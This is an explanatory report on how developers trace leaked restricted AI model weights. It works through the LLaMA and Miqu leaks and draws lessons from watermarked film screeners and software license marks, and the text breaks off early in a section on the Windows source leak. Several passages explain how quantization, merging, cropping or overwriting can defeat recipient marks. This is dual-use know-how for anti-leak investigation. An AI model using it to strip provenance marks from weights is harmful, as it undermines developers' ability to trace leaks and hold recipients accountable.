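# Tracing the source of leaked model weights

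## Restricted model weights, who holds them and how copies have leaked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. What it learns in training is held in its weights, which are billions of numbers in a file. A developer that wants to keep control of the weights stores this file on servers it trusts. Customers send prompts and receive answers without getting access to the weights.

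Some developers give their model weights only to chosen recipients, under conditions such as using them only for research or not sharing them further. These are called *restricted weights*. A cloud company may need a copy to serve the model, a ministry may want to run the model in its own building, and early-access customers or outside testers may get a copy before release. Any recipient can break the conditions and pass on a copy.

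Tracing a leak means identifying which recipient a leaked copy came from. A developer can prepare by giving each recipient a slightly different file, distributing deliberately different versions of the model, or logging who received and opened what.

### What a weight file contains

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes weights as a model's numerical parameters. The arithmetic that uses them is public knowledge. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the last step, in which the program condenses the text so far into a list of numbers *h*, then computes the probability of every possible next fragment as softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Softmax rescales a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. *W* and *b* are weights, and so are the much larger tables of numbers that produce *h*.

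Model weights are stored as ordinary files. Shawn Presser, a programmer who publishes as shawwn, listed the files of LLaMA, a family of four language models from Meta, in *llama-dl*, a download script from March 2023. The smallest model, with about 7 billion parameters, was a single file of 13.5 billion bytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter. The largest, with 65 billion, was eight files totaling about 131 billion bytes. The download also included a half-megabyte table for cutting text into fragments and a settings file of 101 bytes. The whole family took 19 minutes to download on a fast connection.

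Anyone with these files and some code to run them has a working copy of the model. In an interview with The Verge, shawwn estimated that the largest LLaMA would run on a single A100, a data-center chip that then cost about $2 an hour. Whoever holds the files can also change how the model runs. Early users thought LLaMA's output was poor until shawwn changed the settings that control how the program picks each next word.

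A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and fix faults for all users at once. It has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer and cannot switch it off, because the copy runs without contacting the developer. Anyone who holds a copy can also make more at no cost.

Holders can also alter the numbers, and three kinds of alteration matter for tracing.

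*Fine-tuning* is further training, often on a fairly small set of examples, that changes some or all of a model's weights. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, they held back the new weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. People working from the leaked copy were not waiting for any such discussion.

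*Quantization* means storing weights with fewer bits each, which saves memory but loses some precision. Meta quantized its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 16 bits per weight to 8, reducing the space the weights take from about 810 to 405 gigabytes. According to the announcement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, this let the model run "within a single server node". The rounding can erase small differences between copies. If weights are rounded to multiples of 0.05, for example, 0.137 and 0.141 both become 0.15, which removes a hidden difference of 0.004 between two recipients' files.

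*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by averaging them number by number. Plain averaging needs models with the same layout, which in practice usually means models trained from a common ancestor. Averaging the same two weights gives 0.139, which keeps half of the hidden difference.

### From the developer to the last person who can read the file

The *distribution chain* is everyone through whom a copy passes, from the developer to the last person able to read the file. Google's Gemini has one of the longer chains among the strongest models. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described it as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, even on networks not connected to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this for their latest models at the time. Enterprise AI World's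 *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* listed three Singaporean government agencies and the telecoms company KDDI among the customers whose early feedback Google acknowledged. The chain grew in April 2026, when *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026) announced that Cirrascale, an infrastructure provider, would deliver Gemini on premises to public agencies, defense contractors and healthcare organizations, among others.

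In a chain of this general kind, a copy might travel as follows.

1. The developer finishes training and exports a file. Some of its own engineers can already read it.
2. A cloud host or hardware supplier receives the file and loads it onto machines, usually several, with backups.
3. A customer, say a hospital, takes delivery of a machine in its own server room.
4. The hospital pays a contractor to maintain the machine.
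5. One of the contractor's employees has an administrator account and a large enough external disk.

If the developer marked only the copy that went to the host, the mark can trace a leak by the employee at step 5 only as far as the host, because the hospital's copy, the backups and the employee's disk all carry the same mark. To tell apart people whose copies carry the same mark, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a log of who opened the file. A longer chain of recipients also gives more people access. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, an entry in a catalog of AI risks, quotes a survey's warning that a leak becomes more likely, and its source harder to identify, as more people gain access.

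For most of this chain the developer relies on contracts. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers who insist on infrastructure they control are asking labs to hand over frontier models, and that once the weights leave the developer's data center, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract. The standard, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, is meant to provide one. The weights travel encrypted. Before the customer's machine can read them, its processor must produce a signed statement of the hardware and software it is running, and a separate service releases the decryption key only if the statement matches the developer's conditions. Google relies on related hardware. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers customers to training on protecting model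 weights during use, with processors that shield a running program from the machine's operator.

Hardware locks of this kind reduce the number of people who can read the file, but some still can. OPAQUE reported running the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Pogorelec noted that an attacker who extracts the signing key from the chip can produce valid signatures that look the same as an authorized machine's. If a copy does leak, the developer still has to find out where it came from.

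### Four questions about a leaked copy

"Where did it come from?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

- *Is this our model?* The file, or a service that seems to run on it, might be an independent model, or a relative that the developer released openly.
- *Whose copy is it?* Of all the recipients, which one received the copy that this file descends from?
- *Which person released it?* The recipient may be an organization with hundreds of staff, or the victim of a break-in.
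- *By what route did it get out?* A laptop, a misconfigured storage bucket and a shared password call for different repairs, and for different views of who is to blame.

Most research on marking models is about proving who owns a model. A survey by Xu and colleagues divides this work into two types. One type is the *intrinsic* fingerprint, a trait the model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or its characteristic answers to a fixed set of test prompts. An intrinsic fingerprint can help prove that a stolen model is the developer's own, but it can't be used to tell recipients apart if they all received identical files, because every copy has the same traits.

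The other kind, *invasive* fingerprints, requires the developer to change the model. The developer modifies the weights to carry a chosen message *f* and later tries to recover *f* from a suspect copy. If *f* is the same in every copy, it is an ownership mark, and recovering it answers only the first question. If the developer embeds *f*₁ in the first recipient's copy, *f*₂ in the second's and so on, and keeps a secret list of which went where, each message is a *recipient mark*, a hidden difference that identifies one recipient's copy. Researchers call both ownership marks and recipient marks watermarks or fingerprints, so the name alone does not show which question a method can answer.

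Xu and colleagues also want a fingerprint to be reliable, meaning unrelated models should not produce a similar signature. A recipient mark has to meet a harder standard because the copies it must distinguish are almost identical, and confusing two of them would put the blame on an innocent customer.

Text watermarks are statistical signals in the words a model writes. Detecting one shows which model wrote a passage, but usually not which recipient's copy. A mark in the weights can identify the leaked copy, which at best narrows down who leaked it and how. Identifying the person or the route requires records, witnesses or an admission.

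### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights case by case to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan on Friday, March 3, and that it spread quickly. The link was to a torrent, which lets people share files without a central server that could be shut down, because every downloader also passes pieces to others. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a joke about the application process.

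Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak of Meta's model the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release policy, but did not say who leaked the model.

The best evidence about the source was a download link in the torrent itself. While the torrent was still downloading, shawwn looked through the files that had arrived and found a working link to Meta's server. By shawwn's account, Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who left it in the torrent by accident. Meta sent each approved applicant a link, and shawwn thought it likely that each link was unique and that Meta kept a list of them. If so, Meta could check the list to see which applicant had received this one.

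That is an outsider's inference, though a reasonable one, and Meta did not say in its statement to Vice whether anyone had checked. Even a match would have shown only whose link it was, since an approved researcher might have forwarded the email to a colleague or lost control of a mailbox. The evidence was also available only by luck, because it was in a small script beside the weights that the leaker could have deleted.

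The public evidence does not settle whether Meta hid a mark identifying the recipient in the weights themselves. When shawwn compared a set of files from the torrent with a set downloaded from Meta's server through the leaked link, they were identical. But both sets came from the same recipient's allocation, so they would have matched whether or not Meta marked copies. A real test needs files from two different recipients. Recipients can easily make that comparison themselves by exchanging checksums, the short codes that people compute from a file to confirm that a download is intact. If a developer issues the same checksum to everybody, recipients can tell that the copies are all alike.

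Meta's failed attempt to contain the leak shows that nobody can recall leaked weights. Meta disabled the download link within two hours of shawwn publicizing it. About 90 minutes later, shawwn had put a full copy on another company's storage service and pointed the download script there. Meta sent takedown requests, and GitHub's staff acted on at least one. By then, according to Fortune (2023), anyone could download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished.

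On June 6, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against public release, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through Meta's own servers instead. The number of approved researchers matters most for tracing the leak, because it is also the number of suspects.

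### Miqu, January 2024

On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that testers found the model surprisingly strong, close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark, and noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Others suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models with little publicity.

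Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model, and that the copy was "quantised (and watermarked)". It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers.

Mistral publicly confirmed that the model was its own, that the copy belonged to an early-access customer, and that an employee of that customer had leaked it. How the copy got from the customer's systems to Hugging Face remained unexplained.

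Mensch's wording does not support treating the case as the first public success of a recipient mark in model weights. He mentioned the watermark in a parenthesis and did not say that it had led Mistral to the customer. The mark could have been an ownership mark, the same in every copy. Mistral had given the model to only "a few selected customers", so there were few suspects, and the customer or the employee may have confessed. Any of these fits the statement as well as a successful trace does.

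Some later accounts added that the leak was accidental. Xu and colleagues wrote that the employee had made the model public "inadvertently", and The Decoder titled its article *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. But "over-enthusiastic" sounds more like a description of someone who meant to share the model.

Mistral did not try to get the file back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the model removed.

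Users soon began modifying the copy. By the time VentureBeat wrote, another user had published an "unquantized" version. The name is a little misleading, because converting rounded numbers back into a longer format does not restore the lost digits, but the longer format is far easier to train further. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, expected fine-tuned versions "pretty soon". Senku-70B was later fine-tuned from the converted file, and Midnight-Miqu-70B merged that file with another community model. Anyone looking for Mistral's watermark in Midnight-Miqu would have had to detect it after quantization, conversion and merging.

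### Other leaks, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Image generators have leaked too. In June 2023, Stability AI offered SDXL 0.9 for research use only to people who applied with an academic email address, ahead of a general release the next month. Copies of SDXL turned up in a Hugging Face user's repository. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, multimodalart, passed on Stability AI's complaint and told the user to remove the leaked model, and the user deleted the folder. The exchange did not address who had leaked the files.

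In October 2022, Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion 1.5, published the model's weights. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take them down as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, a Hugging Face staff member, replied that Hugging Face did not know what agreement, if any, the two companies had. Stability AI then withdrew the request. The source was known, since Runway had published under its own name. The dispute was over whether Runway had needed permission, which no mark in the file could settle.

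Some leaks only make a model public shortly before its planned release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that a copy of Llama 3.1 405B allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan in July 2024, a day before Meta published the model. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* reported that in August 2025 developers spotted, and shared screenshots of, Hugging Face repositories with "gpt-oss" in their names, shortly before OpenAI launched its open models of that name. A developer may still want to find the source of such a leak, but loses little if it can't.

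Hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Like the other best-known incidents of 2026, this was not a leak of model weights.

In April, a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and had limited to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials along with information from a data leak at another company. They had access on the day Anthropic announced the model. The group reached a running model, and the reports did not describe anyone copying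 its weights. The useful evidence was therefore the contractor's login, since a mark hidden in the weight file would not have helped Anthropic trace this kind of access.

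## What marked film copies revealed about leakers

Mistral never said whether its watermark had led it to the customer that leaked Miqu, so there is no confirmed case among the best-known weight leaks of a mark identifying the recipient who leaked the model. Film studios have confirmed several such cases. Like Mistral, they give valuable copies to outsiders before release, and since 2004 prosecutors, studios and the accused have said publicly where the marks on pirated films led.

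### How studios mark prints and screeners

In 1982 Kodak and the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, developed a code for the film prints that theaters project. The laboratory adds a pattern of tiny dots to several frames of each print. The original negative has no dots, so every print can have its own pattern, and the distributor knows which theater received which print. A pirate who films the screen with a camcorder also films the dots. Deluxe, a post-production company, later used larger reddish-brown dots on bright parts of the picture so they would show up in camcorder recordings. Filmgoers could see them too, and nicknamed them "crap code".

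Digital projection made subtler marks possible. The industry's specification for digital cinema requires a forensic mark, and the first system to comply, Philips's CineFence, hides 35 bits in every five minutes of film, enough for about 34 billion different messages. A two-hour film has room to repeat the message 24 times, so a pirate can't remove it by damaging a few repetitions.

A mark in a theater's copy can identify the theater but not the person who recorded the film with a camcorder. Studios send advance copies, called *screeners*, to awards voters, critics and others in the trade. Each screener goes to a named recipient, so its mark can identify that person, though someone else may have leaked the copy.

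Some screener marks are visible, such as the recipient's name across the picture, and others are hidden. In *A Counter-Forensic Audit Trail*, Fuller and Mazurov pieced together how Deluxe's hidden marks work from patents, court filings and the Sony Pictures emails that WikiLeaks published in 2015. The picture mark seems to rely on enlarging an image very slightly, which shifts one or more of its edges from their position in the master copy. The sound mark mutes tiny fragments of the soundtrack, and Deluxe hides these gaps in sound effects. The sound patent covers analog soundtracks, and Fuller and Mazurov could not establish whether digital screeners have a sound mark.

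A studio can identify a copy's recipient by slightly enlarging certain shots. Suppose it picks 20 shots in a film and, in each copy, either enlarges each one or leaves it alone. Those 20 choices allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different copies. When a pirated file turns up, an investigator compares the 20 shots with the master and records the result as a string of ones and zeros, the *codeword*. The investigator then looks up that string in the *codebook*, the studio's secret list of which recipient got which codeword. The mark can survive a good deal of copying because compression blurs fine detail but does not undo the enlargement.

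The reports that studios receive are short. One that Deluxe sent to Sony about a pirated copy of the 2014 film *Fury* gave a six-digit watermark number for the picture, another for the sound, and the name and number of a digital cinema server. Identifying the leaker then depends on the list of who received each copy. If someone in the mailing room swapped two discs, a correct reading of the watermark would still lead to the wrong name.

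### Carmine Caridi, 2004

For the early 2004 awards season, studios put a new digital watermark into individual screening tapes. Pirated copies of that season's films soon appeared online, and investigators found the new marks in many of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004), the marks in all seven posted films at the center of the case led to Carmine Caridi, an actor and member of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, whose members vote on the Oscars.

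Caridi had been an Academy member for about 22 years. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) states that for at least three years he had supplied virtually every Academy screener, about 60 films a year, to Russell William Sprague of Homewood, Illinois. On January 22, 2004, agents searched Sprague's home and seized copying equipment and hundreds of screeners, many of which he had converted to DVD. Caridi admitted sending the screeners. In April, Sprague pleaded guilty to one felony count of copyright infringement for reproducing and distributing more than 200 screeners.

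The marks survived repeated copying and conversion. By the Justice Department's account, Sprague received VHS tapes, digitized them and made DVDs. Somebody then turned copies into files small enough to share over the internet connections of 2004. Each step changed the picture data throughout, much as quantization changes every number in a weight file, but investigators could still read the code. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004) describes the screeners as DVDs, which would mean one fewer conversion. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-Oscar Piracy Is Escalating* (2005) describes them as VHS tapes, as the Justice Department does.

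Seven matching marks are much stronger evidence than one, because random misreadings would have pointed to different members, and these all pointed to Caridi. The search and Caridi's admission then confirmed the match independently. They also identified Sprague, whom the marks could not have revealed because he was not in any studio's codebook. The public statements do not identify who posted the seven films. Sprague had given DVDs to "a variety of persons", and any of them, or anyone they knew, could have posted the films.

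The case also shows how long leaking can continue when copies are identical. Caridi had been passing on screeners for years, and was caught in the first season when the studios could tell one member's tape from another's.

In November 2004 a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, ordered Caridi to pay Warner Bros. $300,000, the maximum of $150,000 each for *Mystic River* and *The Last Samurai*. Warner Bros. said that forensic work had also tied counterfeit discs in more than 21 countries to master copies made from Caridi's screener and two camcorder recordings. Law Journal Newsletters' *Bit Parts* (2004) reports that Caridi was also ordered to pay $9,600 in legal fees, and that this was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not contest the suit. Because Sprague pleaded guilty and Caridi offered no defense, no opposing expert examined the watermark in either case. The Academy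 expelled Caridi, who owed Warner Bros. and Sony more than $600,000 in all.

### *The Hateful Eight* and other leaks of 2015

On December 20, 2015, a group calling itself Hive-CM8 posted a copy of Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight*, five days before the film was due in theaters. By December 22, the Hollywood Reporter had learned that a watermark linked the copy to a disc meant for Andrew Kosove, co-chief executive of the production company Alcon Entertainment.

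Kosove said the disc had "never touched my hands". According to LAist, an assistant at his office had signed for it. The Escapist reported that FBI agents went to Alcon's headquarters to find out who had handled it after that. Hive-CM8 later apologized and said the copy came from "a guy on the street", Fortune (2015) reported. If that is true, at least one other person handled the disc between Alcon's office and the group.

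Nobody appears to have been charged over the leak. Fuller and Mazurov, who studied the case in detail, knew of no visible arrests for the screener leaks of the next few years either. The trace narrowed a long mailing list to a single delivery, but went no further because the next part of the route left no public record.

How investigators read the mark is also less certain than early reports suggested. Hive-CM8 boasted that it had removed all the digital watermarks and cropped ten lines of the picture to be safe. TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated 'Hateful Eight' Screener to Alcon Executive* described the copy as free of the usual watermarks. But Fuller and Mazurov found the tails of letters from a line of text along the cropped edge. The tails appeared about every ten minutes, for roughly 14 seconds each time. If the timing or the letter spacing differed between copies, the tails alone might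 have been enough to identify the disc.

The file could also have contained hidden marks that the group missed. Or, as Fuller and Mazurov point out, investigators might have obtained the original disc, or heard about Kosove's copy from an informant and claimed the watermark had identified it to frighten other pirates. So the case is good evidence that Kosove's disc was the source, but weaker evidence that a hidden mark survived cropping and compression.

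Two other films, *Creed* and *In the Heart of the Sea*, leaked that season after Warner Bros. sent screeners to a talent agency, Innovative Artists, to forward to a client. Courthouse News reported that the studio sued, alleging that the agency instead stripped the copy protection from the discs, put the films in a shared Google Drive folder, and gave access to managers, friends and family members. Deluxe found the pirated copies and traced their marks to the client, according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros Sues Innovative Artists*.

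By the studio's own account, the mark led to someone who had not leaked anything. A download log from the agency narrowed the search to more than 20 users who had copied the films between December 18 and 22. The agency apologized for "improper sharing" and said that people in Hollywood commonly shared screeners. MediaPost's *Warner Bros Settles With Talent Agency Over Leaked DVD Screeners* reported that the suit had been settled. Nobody publicly identified which of the users had passed the films to a pirate site.

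*The Revenant* appeared online within about a day of *The Hateful Eight*, and in this case prosecutors did identify the uploader. William Kyle Morarity, known online as "clutchit", admitted taking screeners of it and *The Peanuts Movie* without authorization while working on a studio lot, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He copied them to a portable drive and uploaded them from home. A federal court later sentenced him and ordered him to pay more than $1 million, the department announced. If those discs had recipient marks, the marks would have led to the intended recipients, not to Morarity.

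Visible names can mislead in the same way. Ellen DeGeneres's name was on a screener leaked in an earlier season, but she was not the leaker.

### Leaks through suppliers

Films also pass through companies that dub, subtitle or store them, or press them onto discs, and these companies often hold many titles at once. In August 2024, unreleased Netflix episodes, including the second season of *Arcane* and all of *Terminator Zero*, spread on 4chan and X. Animation Magazine's *Netflix Confirms Leaks Came from “Compromised” Post Studio* describes the copies as blurred and watermarked. Netflix blamed a post-production partner without naming it. Iyuno, a company that adapts films and series for other languages, then acknowledged "unauthorized access to confidential content" in a statement that Mateo (2024), of Anime News Network, quoted.

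According to What's on Netflix's *Netflix “Aggressively Taking Action” Against Leaks As Source Is Revealed*, some of the leaked files still had information identifying Iyuno, while somebody had removed it from others. This information helped connect the leak to the company. The article drew on an analysis by MomentPort, whose monitoring tool had found the files online. MomentPort said outsiders had got into an internal web application where Iyuno stored the shows. The company's name on a file could show Netflix where the breach was, but it could not identify the intruders, because they were not on any list of recipients.

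One file with its marks left in was enough to point to the supplier, Iyuno, which helps explain why a careful leaker would want to remove the marks from every file. An episode of *Re:Zero* from the streaming service Crunchyroll leaked the same week, but heise online's *Data leak* reported that it apparently had a different source. Investigators who assumed a single break-in would have blamed Iyuno for that leak too.

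A leak from a disc factory was traced in a different way. Steven Hale worked at a plant in Memphis, Tennessee, that made DVDs and Blu-rays for the major studios. From about February 2021 to March 2022, he stole hundreds of discs before their release dates and sold them through e-commerce sites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Employee at Multinational DVD Company Pleads Guilty to Stealing* (2025). Somebody copied one of them, *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, and put it online more than a month before its official disc release. People downloaded the copy tens of millions of times.

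None of the public accounts of the case mentions a watermark. Discs pressed from the same master are identical, so a code in the film could at best have identified the production run. Piracy Monitor's *Former employee at Memphis replication facility sentenced for pre-release DVD piracy* says the investigation began with a referral from the film industry's anti-piracy group, the Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment. It does not say what prompted the referral, and some of the court documents are under seal. Hale's online sales may well have prompted it, since anyone looking for unreleased discs could have found them.

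The dates fit that explanation. The piracy group EVO released the film in early March 2022, and agents searched Hale's house on or around March 14, according to TorrentFreak's *Employee Who Leaked ‘Spider-Man’ Blu-ray Sentenced to Nearly 5 Years Prison*. That is fast for an investigation starting from a pirated file, so investigators may already have been watching Hale. The agents seized about 1,160 discs. In September 2025 a court sentenced Hale to 57 months in prison, mostly for an unrelated gun charge. The 21-month copyright sentence runs at the same time.

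### Why fewer screeners leaked

Whether marking discourages leaks is a separate question from whether it can trace them. The longest record comes from the writer Andy Baio, who has tracked online leaks of Oscar-nominated films back to 2003. Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* reports his figures for 2015, and TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* covers 2021 and 2022. The screenwriter John August summarized the 2016 count.

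| Oscar year | Nominees that leaked as screeners | Nominees that leaked from any source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 89% (Techdirt); early-2000s figure of 100% (TorrentFreak) | |
| 2015 | 33% | 34 of 36 films |
| 2016 | | 97%, in DVD quality or better |
| 2021 | under 10% | 100%, in high quality |
| 2022, weeks before the ceremony | three films | 88%, in high quality |

Screener leaks fell sharply (middle column), but nearly every nominated film still leaked, with pirates getting copies from other sources (right-hand column). That complicates the credit Baio gave the studios in 2012. After three years of declines, he wrote that their association seemed "to be winning the battle to stop screener leaks", as Silicon Florist (2012) reported.

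In 2015, studios still mailed most screeners as standard-definition DVDs, and only 13% reached voters in high definition. Baio argued that pirates would therefore prefer almost any high-definition source, and such sources were increasingly available before the screeners went out. Once a good copy is online, leaking a screener carries risk for little benefit.

Changes in release schedules also contributed to the decline in screener leaks. In 2016 the median time from a film's release to its first leak was nine days, the shortest since 2008, and it dropped sharply again after 2020. More than half of the films nominated in 2022 had premiered on a streaming service, and pirates could generally copy those on the day they came out. TorrentFreak attributed most of the recent decline in screener leaks to streaming and shorter release windows, and the timing supports this. Over the previous decade,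 screeners of about half the nominees leaked, although marks were in use throughout. That share fell below 10% only when studios changed how they released films.

The Los Angeles Times found significantly more screeners online in the 2005 awards season than the year before, including all five nominees for best picture. Some studios had left watermarks off screeners of films already out on DVD, but the newspaper also described other changes that make the effect of the missing watermarks hard to isolate. The Academy had stopped requiring members to sign a pledge not to share their copies, and DVDs had replaced VHS tapes, so a leaked copy was worth more.

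The studios had also skipped marks where they mattered least, on films already on DVD, which a pirate could copy from a disc bought in a shop. The FBI was investigating leaks of *Million Dollar Baby*, *Spanglish* and *Closer*, which had not opened in theaters until December 2004, so the exemption for films on DVD cannot have covered them. The lapse therefore provides little evidence of what marking had been preventing.

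Leaks increased even though the Academy had expelled Caridi only a year earlier and the press had reported why. Studios had hoped for stronger protection that season from Cinea, a division of Dolby Laboratories, whose player stamped a unique watermark into a film as it played. Cinea offered voters the players for free, but they arrived in mid-December, a month after the first screeners, and no studio had agreed to use them. Some executives worried that older members would find the players a nuisance, or that members spending the winter in Hawaii would not have one.

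A fairer test of deterrence would look only at films that pirates could not yet get any other way. The 2022 leaks offer a small test with three films. A screener of *The Power of the Dog* leaked in September 2021, before the film's December 1 release, and the leaker suggested that a group of early Netflix leaks came from film festival copies. The other two films, *Cyrano* and *Drive My Car*, were not streaming releases. So leakers were still willing to pass on a screener when it was the only good copy around, but three films are too few to measure how many other leaks marking had discouraged. Techdirt's verdict that the studios' efforts produced "absolutely no benefit at all" goes too far, because a count of leaks does not show how many were prevented.

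Arrests of pirates also had an effect, but a late one. Portuguese authorities broke up EVO, known for leaking screeners, at the end of 2022, and TorrentFreak dated the collapse of the screener scene to about then. Baio's share had already fallen below 10% the year before. In early 2025, two new screeners appeared within minutes of each other, including one of the film *September 5*, which had only just reached most theaters.

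Restricted weights are more like that last group of films than like the average Oscar nominee. If a developer never releases a model, pirates have no equivalent of a Blu-ray or stream to copy, so the pressure on recipients does not ease after a few weeks. Given the film figures, developers have little reason to expect marks alone to stop a recipient from leaking.

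## What leaked software revealed about its source

Software is harder to mark than film. A film copy only has to play, but software partners edit, rebuild and run the files they receive on their own machines, as do recipients of model weights. Anyone who can change the files can also change or delete a mark. But people also leave names, addresses and passwords among the files they work on, and these can reveal where a leaked copy came from.

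The software cases involved three kinds of evidence. A *planted mark* is a difference the developer deliberately put into a copy, as the film studios did. An *accidental trace* is identifying information someone unintentionally left in the files, like the download link in the LLaMA torrent. *Account and message records*, such as emails and logins, exist outside the leaked files.

### Marks that identify a customer

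Hornet Plugins' *How we fight piracy* describes a simple planted mark that worked. The company, a small maker of audio software, wanted to know which buyer was passing its products to pirate sites, so it wrote scripts that signed each copy with the buyer's email address at download. When its next product appeared on those sites, the company downloaded the pirated file, read the address and ended that customer's license. It reported a "drastic drop" in pirated copies afterward but gave no figures.

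The case rested on the mark alone. The mark probably worked because the leaker did not know it was there, since an email address in a file is easy to find and delete. Hornet did not mention checking whether somebody else had used the buyer's account. That may be good enough for a small software license, where a mistake would deprive one customer of one product, but wrongly blaming a cloud host or a ministry for a leak would do far more damage.

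Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to imitate attacks on a client's network, had a more elaborate scheme and faced much more determined opponents. Criminals want the program for real attacks, so its maker, now called Fortra, vets buyers. According to Bitdefender's *34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike hacking tool found in the wild*, Google's security staff still found 34 cracked versions, which pirates had altered to run without a valid license. The oldest dated from 2012.

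*Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) explains how the mark works. A tester puts a small program called a *beacon* on the target computer, and the beacon runs commands from a server that the tester controls. Since December 2017, each beacon has contained a number, issued by the maker's license server, that should be unique to one installation. An investigator who finds a beacon on a hacked computer can read the number, and the maker can use it to look up the customer.

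Pirates usually defeated this by overwriting the number with a fixed value, so everyone using the same cracked version shared a number. Hu's team at the security company NCC Group collected 128,340 beacons from more than 24,000 servers between 2018 and 2022. Hu concluded that a beacon with one of the 50 most common numbers was most likely malicious. The altered number could still help separate criminals from legitimate testers, but it no longer identified a customer.

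An altered or copied number can also lead investigators to the wrong party. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity*, by the company Hunt, describes a group of servers that all used the number 1. The servers ran different versions of the program, and the three whose encryption keys were listed each had a different key. Amnesty International had reported the same number in 2020 in connection with FinSpy, a spyware product, but Hunt's researchers found no link between the two cases. Anyone who treated the number as one customer's signature would have blamed that customer for other people's activity.

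Even a genuine number can lead to the wrong party. Hu noted that the ransomware gang Conti spent $60,000 to acquire a valid copy. Conti could hardly have passed the vetting under its own name, so the number in that copy would presumably have pointed to whoever the maker thought it was selling to.

The maker seems to have hidden a second mark in the release notes, a text file that the license server sends to each customer. Hu found that the number of spaces at the ends of lines differed between copies. The program put a checksum of this file in every beacon. Hu thought the file was most likely unique to each installation, and that the maker probably kept a list of the versions it had issued. In some pirated beacons, however, the checksum was blank or missing, and Hu inferred that the pirates had left out the file or erased the value. Anyone with two customers' copies can find such a mark by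 comparing them line by line, as Hu did.

Accidental traces in cracked copies can also mislead. Each server normally generates its own encryption keys the first time it runs, so two servers with the same key should belong to the same operator. But NVISO's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) reported many servers with the same public key, and confirmed that some cracked copies came with the key file already included, so their users could be strangers to one another. Hunt's researchers found seven servers that shared both a rare number and a key. These are more likely to have had one operator, because the number was rare, the servers appeared within about a week of one another, and all but one were on Amazon's network.

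Police and companies later targeted servers running illegal copies. The UK's National Crime Agency worked with Europol, the FBI and other police forces, while private companies helped identify the copies in use. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reported that the time between detecting such a server and taking it down had fallen to under two weeks worldwide. This approach does not require knowing which customer leaked a copy, but it would not reach leaked weights on a private computer.

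### The crash file in the Windows source code

On February 12, 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were circulating online. Source code is the text that programmers write and then build into a working program. According to *Mainsoft Eyed as Windows Source Code Leak*, more than half a million developers had at least some access to Microsoft's code, so there were many possible sources. Microsoft (2004) did not name a source in its statement, but it ruled out a breach of its own network and said the leak was unrelated to the two programs through which it let customers and governments see the code.

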